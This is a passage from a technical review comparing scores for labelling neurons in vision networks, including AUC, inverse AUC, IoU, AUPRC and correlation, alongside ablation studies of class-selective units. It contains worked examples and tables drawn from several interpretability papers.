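The inverse AUC here treats activations as 0 or 1. The unit responds to 90% of the flamingos and 2% of the other wading birds, so "flamingo" is clearly the better description. But the AUC is higher for "wading bird" because that label covers the last five images that make the unit fire.

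The formula gives the rate at which the AUC trades one error for the other. Covering one more firing image raises recall by 1/50. Adding one false label raises C / (C + D) by 1/49,950. One extra firing image therefore makes up for 999 false labels, and in general for

(1 − g) / g

of them, where g is the share of images on which the unit fires. At g = 0.1 the figure is 9. IoU has no such exchange rate that grows with the size of the dataset, since the images with neither firing nor label never enter it.

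This is a stronger argument against relying on the AUC alone than the test results are, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

### The cut-off and the kind of extra label

The 0.001 cut-off is arbitrary. For an ideal unit, it amounts to a minimum concept frequency. The AUC loses more than 0.001 from extra labels when the concept appears in over 0.2% of images, and the inverse AUC loses more than 0.001 from missing labels when the concept appears in over 0.4%. The simulations use frequencies of 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Both scores lose more than 0.001 at the first three, and the paper reports 60% for them only for that reason. Different frequencies would give a different percentage.

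Oikarinen and colleagues tried other cut-offs on the output units of the ViT-B-16.

| Required fall | AUC, extra labels | Balanced accuracy, extra labels | Inverse AUC, missing labels | IoU, missing labels | IoU, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85% | 99.8% | 78% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 29% | 23% | 21% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 4% | 4% | 92% | 98% |

At the lowest cut-off, balanced accuracy passes both tests, so the AUC would probably pass too if computed as defined. To avoid relying on a fixed cut-off, the researchers define a score as passing if its loss stays above some positive number however rare the concept is. IoU meets this condition because its loss is 0.5 at every frequency, but the AUC and inverse AUC don't. This criterion is cleaner, but proving that a score meets it requires a formula for the loss. How much the criterion matters in practice depends on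 how rare the concepts are. The AUC is sensitive enough for the bird features, but it may not be for sparse autoencoder features, many of which are active on very few images.

A second objection is that real descriptions don't go wrong at random. Someone who describes a unit too broadly writes "dog" instead of "pug", and the wrongly included images are other dogs. To check this, the researchers added labels by switching to the smallest broader category in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, and removed labels by switching to the concept's largest subcategory.

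| Score | Random extra labels | Real broader category | Random deletion | Real narrower category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 0% | 96% | 93% |
| AUC | 17% | 52% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| Inverse AUC | 100% | 96% | 52% | 54% |
| IoU | 100% | 99.8% | 97% | 92% |

The researchers call the results essentially identical. That is fair for most scores but not for the AUC, which detects the real broader category three times as often as the random one, though it still fails by a wide margin. The size of real categories may explain the difference. Random labels only double the size of the concept, but a broader category can contain many classes. For an ideal unit that responds to one ImageNet class, a category of two classes lowers the AUC by 0.0005, and a category of three lowers it by just over 0.001, which is enough to count as a fall. An experiment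 with random labels is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers tripled the labels of the ViT-B-16 output units instead of doubling them, the share of units whose AUC fell rose from 30% to 59%.

So the AUC can detect a label that is far too broad, but it is poor at detecting one that is only two or three times too broad, which is harder to notice by looking at images.

### What a pass does not establish

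Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary conditions, so a score that fails shouldn't be used alone, but one that passes may still be poor. For example, a score that gives 1 to a perfect match and 0 to everything else would pass on ideal units but would be useless for ranking imperfect labels.

Cosine similarity is a more realistic example, since it passes the tests on both real and ideal units. Adding 1 to all the activations of an ideal unit with g = 0.001 makes it give 2 for its concept and 1 for everything else. This change is unimportant because the next layer can subtract the constant. But the cosine similarity with the correct label is then only 0.063. It rises to 0.067 if random additions double the number of labels, and reaches nearly 1 for a label that fits every image. Cosine similarity passed because the units in the tests were close to 0 on most inputs. Correlation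 subtracts the mean, so the constant has no effect on it. The researchers recommend correlation over cosine similarity for this reason, and it also came first in their separate comparison on units with known functions.

The tests also don't cover labels that are wrong in other ways. For example, the label "boat" for a unit that responds to water is neither a random subset nor a random superset of the correct label. When labels cover whole images, every score in the table can be high for this wrong label.

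### Is the AUC wrong for rare concepts in general?

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, their results agree with existing statistical knowledge that the AUC is a poor choice for imbalanced data, whereas AUPRC and F1 are designed for it. Many people who evaluate classifiers believe this, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the general claim is false. (AUROC is another name for the AUC of a classifier.) They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and 135 cite only works that don't make it.

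Their main result expresses both scores through the false positive rate, which is the share of negative cases that a threshold wrongly accepts. Each true case in turn sets the threshold at its own score, and the results are averaged:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negative cases) × average of (false positive rate / share of all cases accepted)

The only difference between AUROC and AUPRC that depends on the classifier is that AUPRC divides by the share of cases accepted. This share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues show that swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when the two cases have high scores. Which measure is better therefore depends on which mistakes matter,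 not on how rare the true cases are.

They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how the classifier will be used, and when missing a true case is harmful, as in cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They warn that AUPRC can favour one group of people over another. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, selecting changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in one version made it worse within the 1% group. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates, but it grew as the gap between the rates widened.

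The formula also explains the result for ideal units. Treat firing as the truth and the doubled concept labels as the prediction. The false positive rate is g / (1 − g), which is tiny for a rare concept. The labels accept a share 2g of all images, so

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − g) × (g / (1 − g)) / (2g) = 0.5

The division by 2g cancels the rarity. AUPRC loses 0.5 at any frequency, while the AUC loses almost nothing.

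The two papers therefore conflict less than their wording suggests. A label should identify the images on which a unit fires, so a label that is right for only one in ten of the images it covers is a bad one. False positives are the more serious mistake here, as in the molecule example, so the advice of McDermott and colleagues favours AUPRC. Oikarinen and colleagues reach a sound verdict on labels, but it depends on what labels are for and can't be justified by rarity alone.

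### When insensitivity to frequency helps

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend the AUC on different grounds in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers on datasets of 10,000 cases, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negative ones. Each classifier's AUC stayed constant across the datasets, while its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, dividing by it or rescaling did not remove the effect, because the size of the effect depends on the classifier. The 2026 guide from *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example in which the same classifier has an AUPRC of 0.918 when half the cases are positive and 0.463 when 5% are.

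The same issue arises when researchers test one unit and one label on two datasets. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of flamingo images and 0.1% of all other images. Flamingos make up 0.1% of a general dataset and 5% of a collection of bird photographs.

| Score for "flamingo" | General dataset | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.47 | 0.98 |
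| IoU | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The unit behaves the same way on both sets of images, but only the inverse AUC shows this. The AUC changes because it depends on how often the concept appears, though not on how often the unit fires. Someone comparing the IoUs might conclude that the unit detects flamingos better in bird photographs.

The inverse AUC's insensitivity to label frequency is reasonable when the label stays the same and the dataset or the unit changes. When the unit stays the same and the label changes, the score leaves out evidence needed to choose between labels, because frequency is a large part of what distinguishes "flamingo" from "wading bird". Defenders of the AUC have the first kind of comparison in mind. They compare classifiers on a fixed set of true cases, but a search for the label with the highest inverse AUC changes that set with every candidate.

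Later papers on classifiers still disagree. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no reason to call the AUROC misleading, and says AUPRC values are lower because the two scores measure different things. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) adopts McDermott and colleagues' view that neither is always preferable. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites a 2015 study to repeat the older claim that the AUROC can mislead when positive cases are rare. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUROC because a small false positive rate can still mean many false positives among the detections. This objection concerns how much false positives matter, which McDermott and colleagues already accept as a reason to use another score, but the paper finds AUPRC unsuitable too.

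*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects models by AUPRC because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. It notes that AUPRC values aren't comparable between datasets where the condition's frequency differs, and also reports AUROC.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a score should be hard to do well on. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) criticises the correlation between two yes-or-no lists as too conservative, because it drops to 0.61 when a classifier misses just two observations out of ten. In that example the classifier finds two of the four true cases and makes no other mistake, which is exactly the missing-labels test at g = 0.4. For an ideal unit, the correlation after deletion is

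√((1 − g) / (2 − g))

which gives 0.61. The property that this paper counts against correlation is the one that Oikarinen and colleagues require.

### Combining the two AUCs

The AUC misses labels that are too broad and the inverse AUC misses labels that are too narrow, so a score that is high only when both are high should catch both problems. Oikarinen and colleagues tried the harmonic mean, which is also how F1 combines recall and precision. For an ideal unit with a rare concept, adding or removing labels leaves one of the two AUCs at 0.75 and the other near 1. The harmonic mean is then about 0.86, a loss of 0.14 in both tests.

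The combination passes both tests on ideal units at every frequency. On real units, its score fell for 96% of the ViT-B-16 outputs in the missing-labels test and 99.8% in the extra-labels test. For the hidden units of the ResNet-50, the figures were 89%, just short of the 90% mark, and 99.9%. The harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and its inverse did slightly better and passed in both networks. Combining two scores doesn't help if they have the same weakness. Recall combined with AUC still failed the extra-labels test, falling for fewer than 20% of units in either network.

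The researchers regard these results as preliminary. The combination also needs concept labels for the whole dataset, which is far more labelling than recall needs. Where those labels exist, correlation is simpler and needs no firing threshold.

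## Testing the scores on units whose function is known

Adding and removing labels shows whether a score changes when a label is damaged, but not whether it ranks the right label above other real candidates. To test that, researchers need units whose right label they already know, and the easiest ones to find are in a classifier's output layer. A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 output units, one for each class. Training pushes the "submarine" unit towards high activations on photographs of submarines and low activations on everything else, so a good score should rank "submarine" above the other 999 classes for that unit.

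Researchers know what an output unit was trained to detect, which may differ from what it actually detects. If a network often mistakes other ships for submarines, a broader label may describe its "submarine" unit better, but the test would count a score as wrong for favouring that label. Even an ideal score might therefore fail the test on a few units.

### Naming output units with INVERT and Network Dissection

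Bykov and colleagues used output units to compare INVERT, which picks the label with the highest inverse AUC, with Network Dissection, which picks the one with the highest IoU. They tested two segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and three ordinary classifiers. The table gives the share of output units that each method named correctly.

| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
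|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | segmentation | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN | segmentation | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | classification | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet | classification | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | classification | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The two methods performed almost the same on the segmentation networks. The percentages correspond to 77 correct names out of 81 for Network Dissection and 80 for INVERT on Mask R-CNN, and 20 out of 21 for both on FCN. The one unit INVERT missed in each network is presumably the background unit, which has no object label to match. If so, INVERT named every object unit in both networks, and Network Dissection missed only three. INVERT used only image labels and the largest activation in each map, while Network Dissection needed the outlines of the objects.

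The large gap on the classifiers is weaker evidence about IoU than it seems, because the test suited Network Dissection badly. ImageNet has no object outlines, so the researchers made masks from its bounding boxes, the rectangles people have drawn around objects. A classifier's output unit also gives one number for the whole photograph instead of an activation map, so it can't indicate where the submarine is.

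Suppose this number is spread over the whole image, so that either every pixel fires or none does. The test used 20,000 images, or about 20 per class, and Network Dissection's usual threshold would make each unit fire on its top 100 images. Suppose those 100 include all 20 submarine photographs, with boxes that cover 30% of each picture, and 10 of the 20 aircraft carrier photographs, with boxes that cover 70%.

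| Label for the "submarine" unit | IoU with boxes | IoU with image labels |
|---|---|---|
| "submarine" | 6/100 = 0.060 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| "aircraft carrier" | 7/107 = 0.065 | 10/110 = 0.09 |

The wrong label wins with boxes because aircraft carriers fill more of the picture, but the right one wins easily with image labels. The published results fit this kind of explanation. INVERT's accuracy varied by 14 percentage points across the three classifiers, but Network Dissection's stayed at about 19%, which suggests that something common to all three tests limited Network Dissection.

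INVERT's own errors may come partly from the inverse AUC, which a few odd photographs can lower a lot. Suppose that, in the full set of 50,000 validation images (50 per class), 48 submarine photographs activate the unit more than any other image does, and the other two, perhaps taken inside the vessel, rank in the middle. The inverse AUC for "submarine" is (48 + 2 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.98. If the 50 photographs of aircraft carriers each rank behind about 500 images of other things, "aircraft carrier" scores 0.99 and becomes the label. But if the unit fires on its top 50 images, the IoU is 0.92 for "submarine" and at most 0.02 for "aircraft carrier".

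### True labels against random ones

Kopf and colleagues ran a more basic check on CoSy, which tests a label by generating images of it. They took 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers and scored each unit twice, once with images of its own class and once with images of a class drawn at random. The random class could occasionally be the unit's own class. The table gives averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

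| Network | Inverse AUC, true | Inverse AUC, random | Mean difference, true | Mean difference, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.21 | 6.5 ± 2.1 | −0.1 ± 0.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.22 | 7.1 ± 1.8 | −0.2 ± 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.23 | 7.7 ± 2.1 | −0.1 ± 0.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 0.1 ± 1.1 |

The true labels would not score so close to 1 if the generator drew the wrong things or if the networks responded abnormally to synthetic pictures, so the check rules out these serious faults. The standard deviation of 0.09 for ResNet-18 is about what one unit scoring near 0.35 among 50 otherwise near-perfect units would produce. A single ambiguous class name could cause such a low score. For example, a generator could draw "crane" as the bird or the machine.

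But a random class is usually easy to distinguish from the correct one, because most pairs of ImageNet classes have little in common. The test therefore mainly shows whether CoSy can tell a submarine from something like a pug or a teapot. The errors that matter in practice are closer to the correct label, such as "ship" or "yellow submarine", and the test includes no such labels.

The random scores have a standard deviation of about 0.21, five times the 0.04 expected for 50 unrelated images, because images of one class tend to rank high or low together. If the random scores for ResNet-18 follow a bell curve, about 6% of them exceed 0.8, or about 60 of the 1,000 classes. A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence for a label chosen as the best of many, even though the average random label scores below 0.5.

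### Ranking every pair of unit and concept

Oikarinen and colleagues set a harder test, and aimed it at the scores instead of at a labelling method. They scored every unit against every concept on a list, put all the pairs in one ranking and measured how far the right pairs stood above the wrong ones. Their measure, meta-AUPRC, is the AUPRC of that ranking. Going down the list from the highest score, one notes at each right pair what share of the pairs so far are right, then averages those shares. (Tied pairs enter the list together.)

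Consider two units and two concepts:

| | "submarine" | "lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine unit | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lamp unit | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ranked from highest to lowest score, the pairs are right (0.9), wrong (0.7), right (0.6) and wrong (0.4). The share of right pairs so far is 1 at the first right pair and 2/3 at the second, and averaging these gives a meta-AUPRC of 0.83. Each unit's right label scores higher than its wrong one, but the meta-AUPRC is below 1 because one unit's wrong label scores higher than the other unit's right label. Meta-AUPRC therefore also tests whether a value such as 0.7 means the same for different units and concepts. That matters for comparing units or setting a cut-off, but not for choosing the best label for one unit.

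The researchers used a random 5% of the units to choose settings such as the firing threshold and tested on the rest. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this leaves 950 units and 950,000 unit-class pairs, 950 of which are correct. A score that ordered the pairs at random would get about 0.001.

The test covered ten settings, eight with images and two with language models. The caption of the paper's table of averages mentions eight settings, but the averages cover all ten. The last column below covers only the image settings.

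| Score | All ten settings | Eight image settings |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Correlation was best on average and ranked third or higher in every setting. All five scores that passed the tests with missing and extra labels have higher averages than recall and the two AUCs. The order of the two AUCs means little, because it reverses when the language models are left out.

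The averages combine very different results. In the next table, "dataset" means the concept labels came from people's annotations, and "SigLIP" means they came from the image-text model.

| Units | Labels | Recall | AUC | Inverse AUC | IoU | AUPRC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, 1,000 classes | dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT-B-16, 1,000 classes | SigLIP | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
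| ViT-B-16, with broader categories | dataset | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B-16, with broader categories | SigLIP | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18, scene classes | dataset | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, scene classes | SigLIP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Bird classifier, concept units | dataset | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
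| Linear probes for bird features | see below | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The first row reverses the result from INVERT's comparison. With image labels instead of boxes, IoU reaches 0.9989 on ImageNet output units, while the inverse AUC reaches only 0.9415. The two studies use different networks and measures, so they don't conflict directly. But IoU can clearly identify output units, and the 19% that Network Dissection achieved is probably due to the masks and the missing maps.

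Recall also scores 0.9989 in that row, the same as IoU and precision. Every ImageNet class has 50 validation images, and a fixed threshold makes every unit fire on the same number of images. Recall, precision and IoU then depend only on how many of the firing images belong to the class, and all three rise with that count. They therefore rank the pairs in the same order, so a test on classes of equal size can't show which of the three is the better score.

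The difference between the scores appears once the candidate concepts vary in size. Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 units for broader categories and included those categories in the list of concepts. Recall's meta-AUPRC fell from 0.9989 to 0.083, while IoU's fell only to 0.876. For a unit that fires only on pugs, recall gives broader categories such as "dog" the same perfect score as "pug". A meta-AUPRC of 0.083 is equivalent to every right pair being tied with eleven wrong ones. The mean activation difference fell almost as far, to 0.19, probably because a "dog" unit responds about as strongly to pugs as to dogs in general.

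This also shows that a comparison with random labels is a weak test of a score. Recall ranks the right class above nearly all the others when the alternatives are 999 separate classes, so it would easily pass a check like CoSy's. But it fails when the alternatives include broader categories that contain the right class.

Labels from SigLIP lower most of the results, as expected if some of the labels are wrong. Recall with broader categories is an exception, rising from 0.08 to 0.58, possibly because SigLIP doesn't reliably give a photograph of a pug a high score for "animal", so the broad labels no longer fit all the images that make a unit fire. SigLIP's labels also change which score does best, with AUPRC beating correlation in all three comparisons on image classifiers. SigLIP gives graded scores instead of yes or no, and AUPRC can use their whole ranking. Researchers who use SigLIP to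 label images for hidden units therefore have some reason to report both AUPRC and correlation.

The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC did well when labels were added or removed, but its results here are mixed. With dataset labels and broader categories it reaches 0.90, which is higher than its two parts (0.71 and 0.81) but lower than correlation (0.94). With SigLIP's labels it reaches 0.66, lower than AUC alone.

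### Why inverse AUC does well on the bird classifier

The concept bottleneck model for birds is the clearest exception to the overall ranking. It has 112 units trained on features such as wing colour. On these units, inverse AUC scored 0.896 and correlation 0.888, while IoU scored 0.639 and recall 0.396.

Concept frequency probably explains much of this. The bird features are common enough for the inverse AUC to detect wrong labels, as the test with missing labels showed.

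A second cause lies in the threshold. The researchers choose one firing share for all units, which suits classes of equal size but not bird features, some of which are far more common than others. Suppose every unit fires on 10% of the images, and compare two pairs:

| Pair | Highest possible or expected IoU | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect unit for a feature on 40% of images, right label | 0.25 | 1 |
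| Perfect unit for a feature on 10% of images, wrong label that fits 12% and shares half its images with the right one | 0.38 | about 0.73 |

IoU ranks the wrong pair above the right one, because the first unit can fire on only a quarter of the images that show its feature. The inverse AUC uses no threshold and ranks the pairs correctly. The published figures mostly follow this division between scores that need the threshold and scores that don't. AUC, IoU, precision and AUPRC need it and score between 0.64 and 0.70, while correlation and inverse AUC don't and score about 0.89.

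However, a score that needs no threshold can still do poorly. The AUPRC with the roles of unit and label swapped needs no threshold, but it scored only 0.40. Its chance level equals the concept's frequency, so a common concept gets a fairly high score with any unit. For unrelated pairs, the inverse AUC is about 0.5 and correlation is about 0 at every frequency, which makes their values easier to compare between concepts.

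Recall has another problem, because bird features tend to occur together. If the birds that most strongly activate a "black wing" unit also have black backs, both labels have a recall of 1, even if many other black-backed birds don't activate it.

Inverse AUC's lead of 0.007 over correlation is too small to mean much. About 107 units remained after tuning, so a single unit could change the average by more than that. Cosine similarity scored slightly higher than either, at 0.899. But when the researchers added 1 to every activation of these units, its score dropped to 0.04, while the other scores didn't change.

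The exception doesn't recur in the second set of bird units, which are linear probes on CLIP trained to detect the same 112 features. Correlation scores highest at 0.47, followed by cosine similarity at 0.41 and inverse AUC at 0.37. The probes are less accurate than the concept units (89.8% against 96.8%), which may explain why every score does worse on them, because a unit that follows its intended concept only loosely may match another concept better. The source of the labels is also uncertain, because the paper lists it as the dataset in the description of the setting but as SigLIP in the results table.

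### From output units to hidden ones

Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on their ranking, because output units may differ systematically from hidden ones. Training assigns each output unit one concept, and the unit's activation is close to 0 on nearly all images without that concept. The bird classifier's concept units are inside the network, but training assigned their concepts too. An ordinary hidden unit has no assigned concept, and what it responds to may not match any label on the list.

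Kopf and colleagues face the same difficulty with hidden layers, where, as they note, nobody knows the right answer. A test on output units therefore can't show whether CoSy's scores are lower in early layers because the labels are worse or because of the scoring itself.

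## Switching units off to see whether the network uses them

Even a correct label only describes when a unit fires. Later layers might rely heavily on a unit labelled "lamp" or ignore it, and its recall, IoU and AUC would be the same either way. Researchers use ablation to test whether the network relies on a unit. They set the unit's activation to zero for every image, run the network again without retraining it, and measure how much the network's output changes. For a channel in a convolutional network, they set the whole activation map to zero.

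Freiesleben, who called for such tests, counts a unit as representing a concept only if the unit activates when the concept is present and removing the unit stops the concept from influencing the network's predictions.

### Class selectivity and average damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that favour one class matter more than other units. They took the class with the highest average activation and compared it with the rest:

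class selectivity = (average on that class − average on all other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class and 1 if only one class activates it. They computed it for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then removed each unit in turn and measured how much the network's average error on test images changed.

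The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet-50, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

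The result provides little evidence about concept labels, because a unit can match a concept perfectly without responding most to any single class. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for every animal and 1 for every vehicle. Its inverse AUC for "animal" is 1, but its class selectivity is only (10 − 6) / (10 + 6) = 0.25, because five of the nine other classes are also animals. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their findings might not extend to it.

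### Selectivity measures that disagree

The index can also overstate how selective a unit is for a class. Gale and colleagues computed it for 2,239 units in AlexNet's layer fc7, and 1,487 of them scored above 0.9. Only 14 had more than 90% of their 60 most strongly activating images come from a single class. The unit with the highest selectivity in any hidden layer scored 0.94, but only 11 of its 100 most strongly activating images came from the class for which it had that score.

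These gaps arise because the index compares averages. If a unit's activation is 0 for every image except one, its selectivity is 1, even if that image's class contains a hundred images. If a unit's activation is 0.9 for one class and 0.8 for all others, its selectivity is only 0.06, although the images that activate it most all belong to that class.

Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which show buses, and took the 100 photographs from the full set that activated each unit most strongly. The table lists five of these units, with IoU values from Network Dissection.

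| Unit | IoU for "bus" | Share of the 100 strongest images that show a bus | Selectivity for "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (scenes), unit 20 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| VGG-16 (scenes), unit 131 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| GoogLeNet (scenes), unit 824 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet), unit 494 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet), unit 582 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Unit 494 has the highest IoU for buses in its layer, yet none of its 100 strongest images shows a bus. The two VGG-16 units have almost the same selectivity, but buses make up 53% of the strongest images for one and 8% for the other. The scores probably disagree partly because Network Dissection computed IoU on Broden, while the other two scores use ImageNet. Even so, a study that relates "selectivity" to ablation damage could reach a different result with a different score. But Morcos and colleagues got similar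 results when they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes, so the choice of index is unlikely to explain their whole finding.

### Losses that the average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, instead questioned how damage was measured. They removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet or on 365 kinds of scene, and recorded the loss of accuracy for each class.

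Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered a scene network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 equally common classes, so a 50-point loss in one class lowers it by just 0.14 points. Removing a unit that contributes one point to each of 100 classes would lower it by 0.27 points, making that unit look twice as important.

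More than half the units in the fifth convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet lower accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed individually. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will lose accuracy by chance. Suppose removing a unit randomly turns 5% of each class's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, the largest loss would typically be 6 or 7 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for losses of 23 or 50 points, but it may account for much of a loss near 10. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, obtained by rotating the layer's axes, and found smaller worst-class losses than for the original units. This is a fair control because it also uses the largest loss across classes.

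Both groups found that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less. But Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit causes a larger loss in the class it affects most. This reconciles the two studies for ImageNet, where a large loss in one of 1,000 classes barely changes average accuracy. It works less well for CIFAR-10, where a loss of 50 points in one of ten classes would lower the average by a noticeable 5 points.

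A unit's highest IoU with any concept also correlated with its worst-class loss, though less strongly than class selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units aligned with concepts contribute to many classes. To predict which class each unit's removal would damage most, they trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets and tested it on two others. It was right for 38.7% of units when given each unit's IoU with every concept and 38.1% when given class selectivity, a difference of about three units out of 512. Guessing at random among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, although always naming an easily damaged class would do better. The IoU scores therefore contain information about what units are used for, but the classifier using them was still wrong for most units.

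### Removing several units at once

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by an average of about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* applied a similar test to a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The researchers ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. They ranked the units using training images and measured the effect of removing them using separate images. Chance is 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last.

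| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units are therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

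The labels agree with the ablation results here. The four most important units for ski resorts are labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Across the layer, units that ranked among the top four for many classes tended to have a higher IoU with some concept than units that were important to one class or none. This fits the suggestion that a unit that matches a concept well is useful for many classes, since a concept such as trees helps to identify many kinds of scene.

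However, the researchers chose these units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. They ran a stricter test of the labels on a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns random numbers into pictures of churches, this time choosing units by IoU alone and then removing them. Removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" reduced the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, while buildings and other objects stayed much the same. Forcing 20 door units to fire added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

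The GAN result is the closest of these to what Freiesleben asks for, because IoU picked units that turned out to produce the concept. But nearly half the tree area remained with those units off, so other units also produce trees. A generator also differs from a classifier because its units fire before the picture exists and help create it.

Freiesleben finds the evidence from classifiers unconvincing. He estimates that removing one unit lowers class accuracy by about 8% on average, and expects that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. The experiments on groups of units make that prediction doubtful, since removing five or ten well-chosen units can do severe damage. But they don't refute it, because the researchers chose those units by their effect on a class and not by a shared label.

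### Why matching and use come apart

A unit can match a concept and still be dispensable because another unit carries the same information. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 when snow is present, and the next layer detects snow whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. The layer can still detect snow after either unit is removed, but not after both are. Ablating one unit at a time would therefore make both look unnecessary. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this redundancy may help explain why ablating many units at once had suggested that selectivity is beneficial, while single-unit ablations had not.

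The next layer may also give a unit's signal little weight, or the task may not need the concept. A network that sorts photographs by scene might respond to the colour of cars without needing it for any of its classes.

Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to develop such units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to their later paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks do not need to learn selectivity, and learning it can sometimes impair them. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' findings, because a network may rely on its waterfall unit even though it could have learned to recognise waterfalls in another way. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the first few epochs, or passes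 through the training images.

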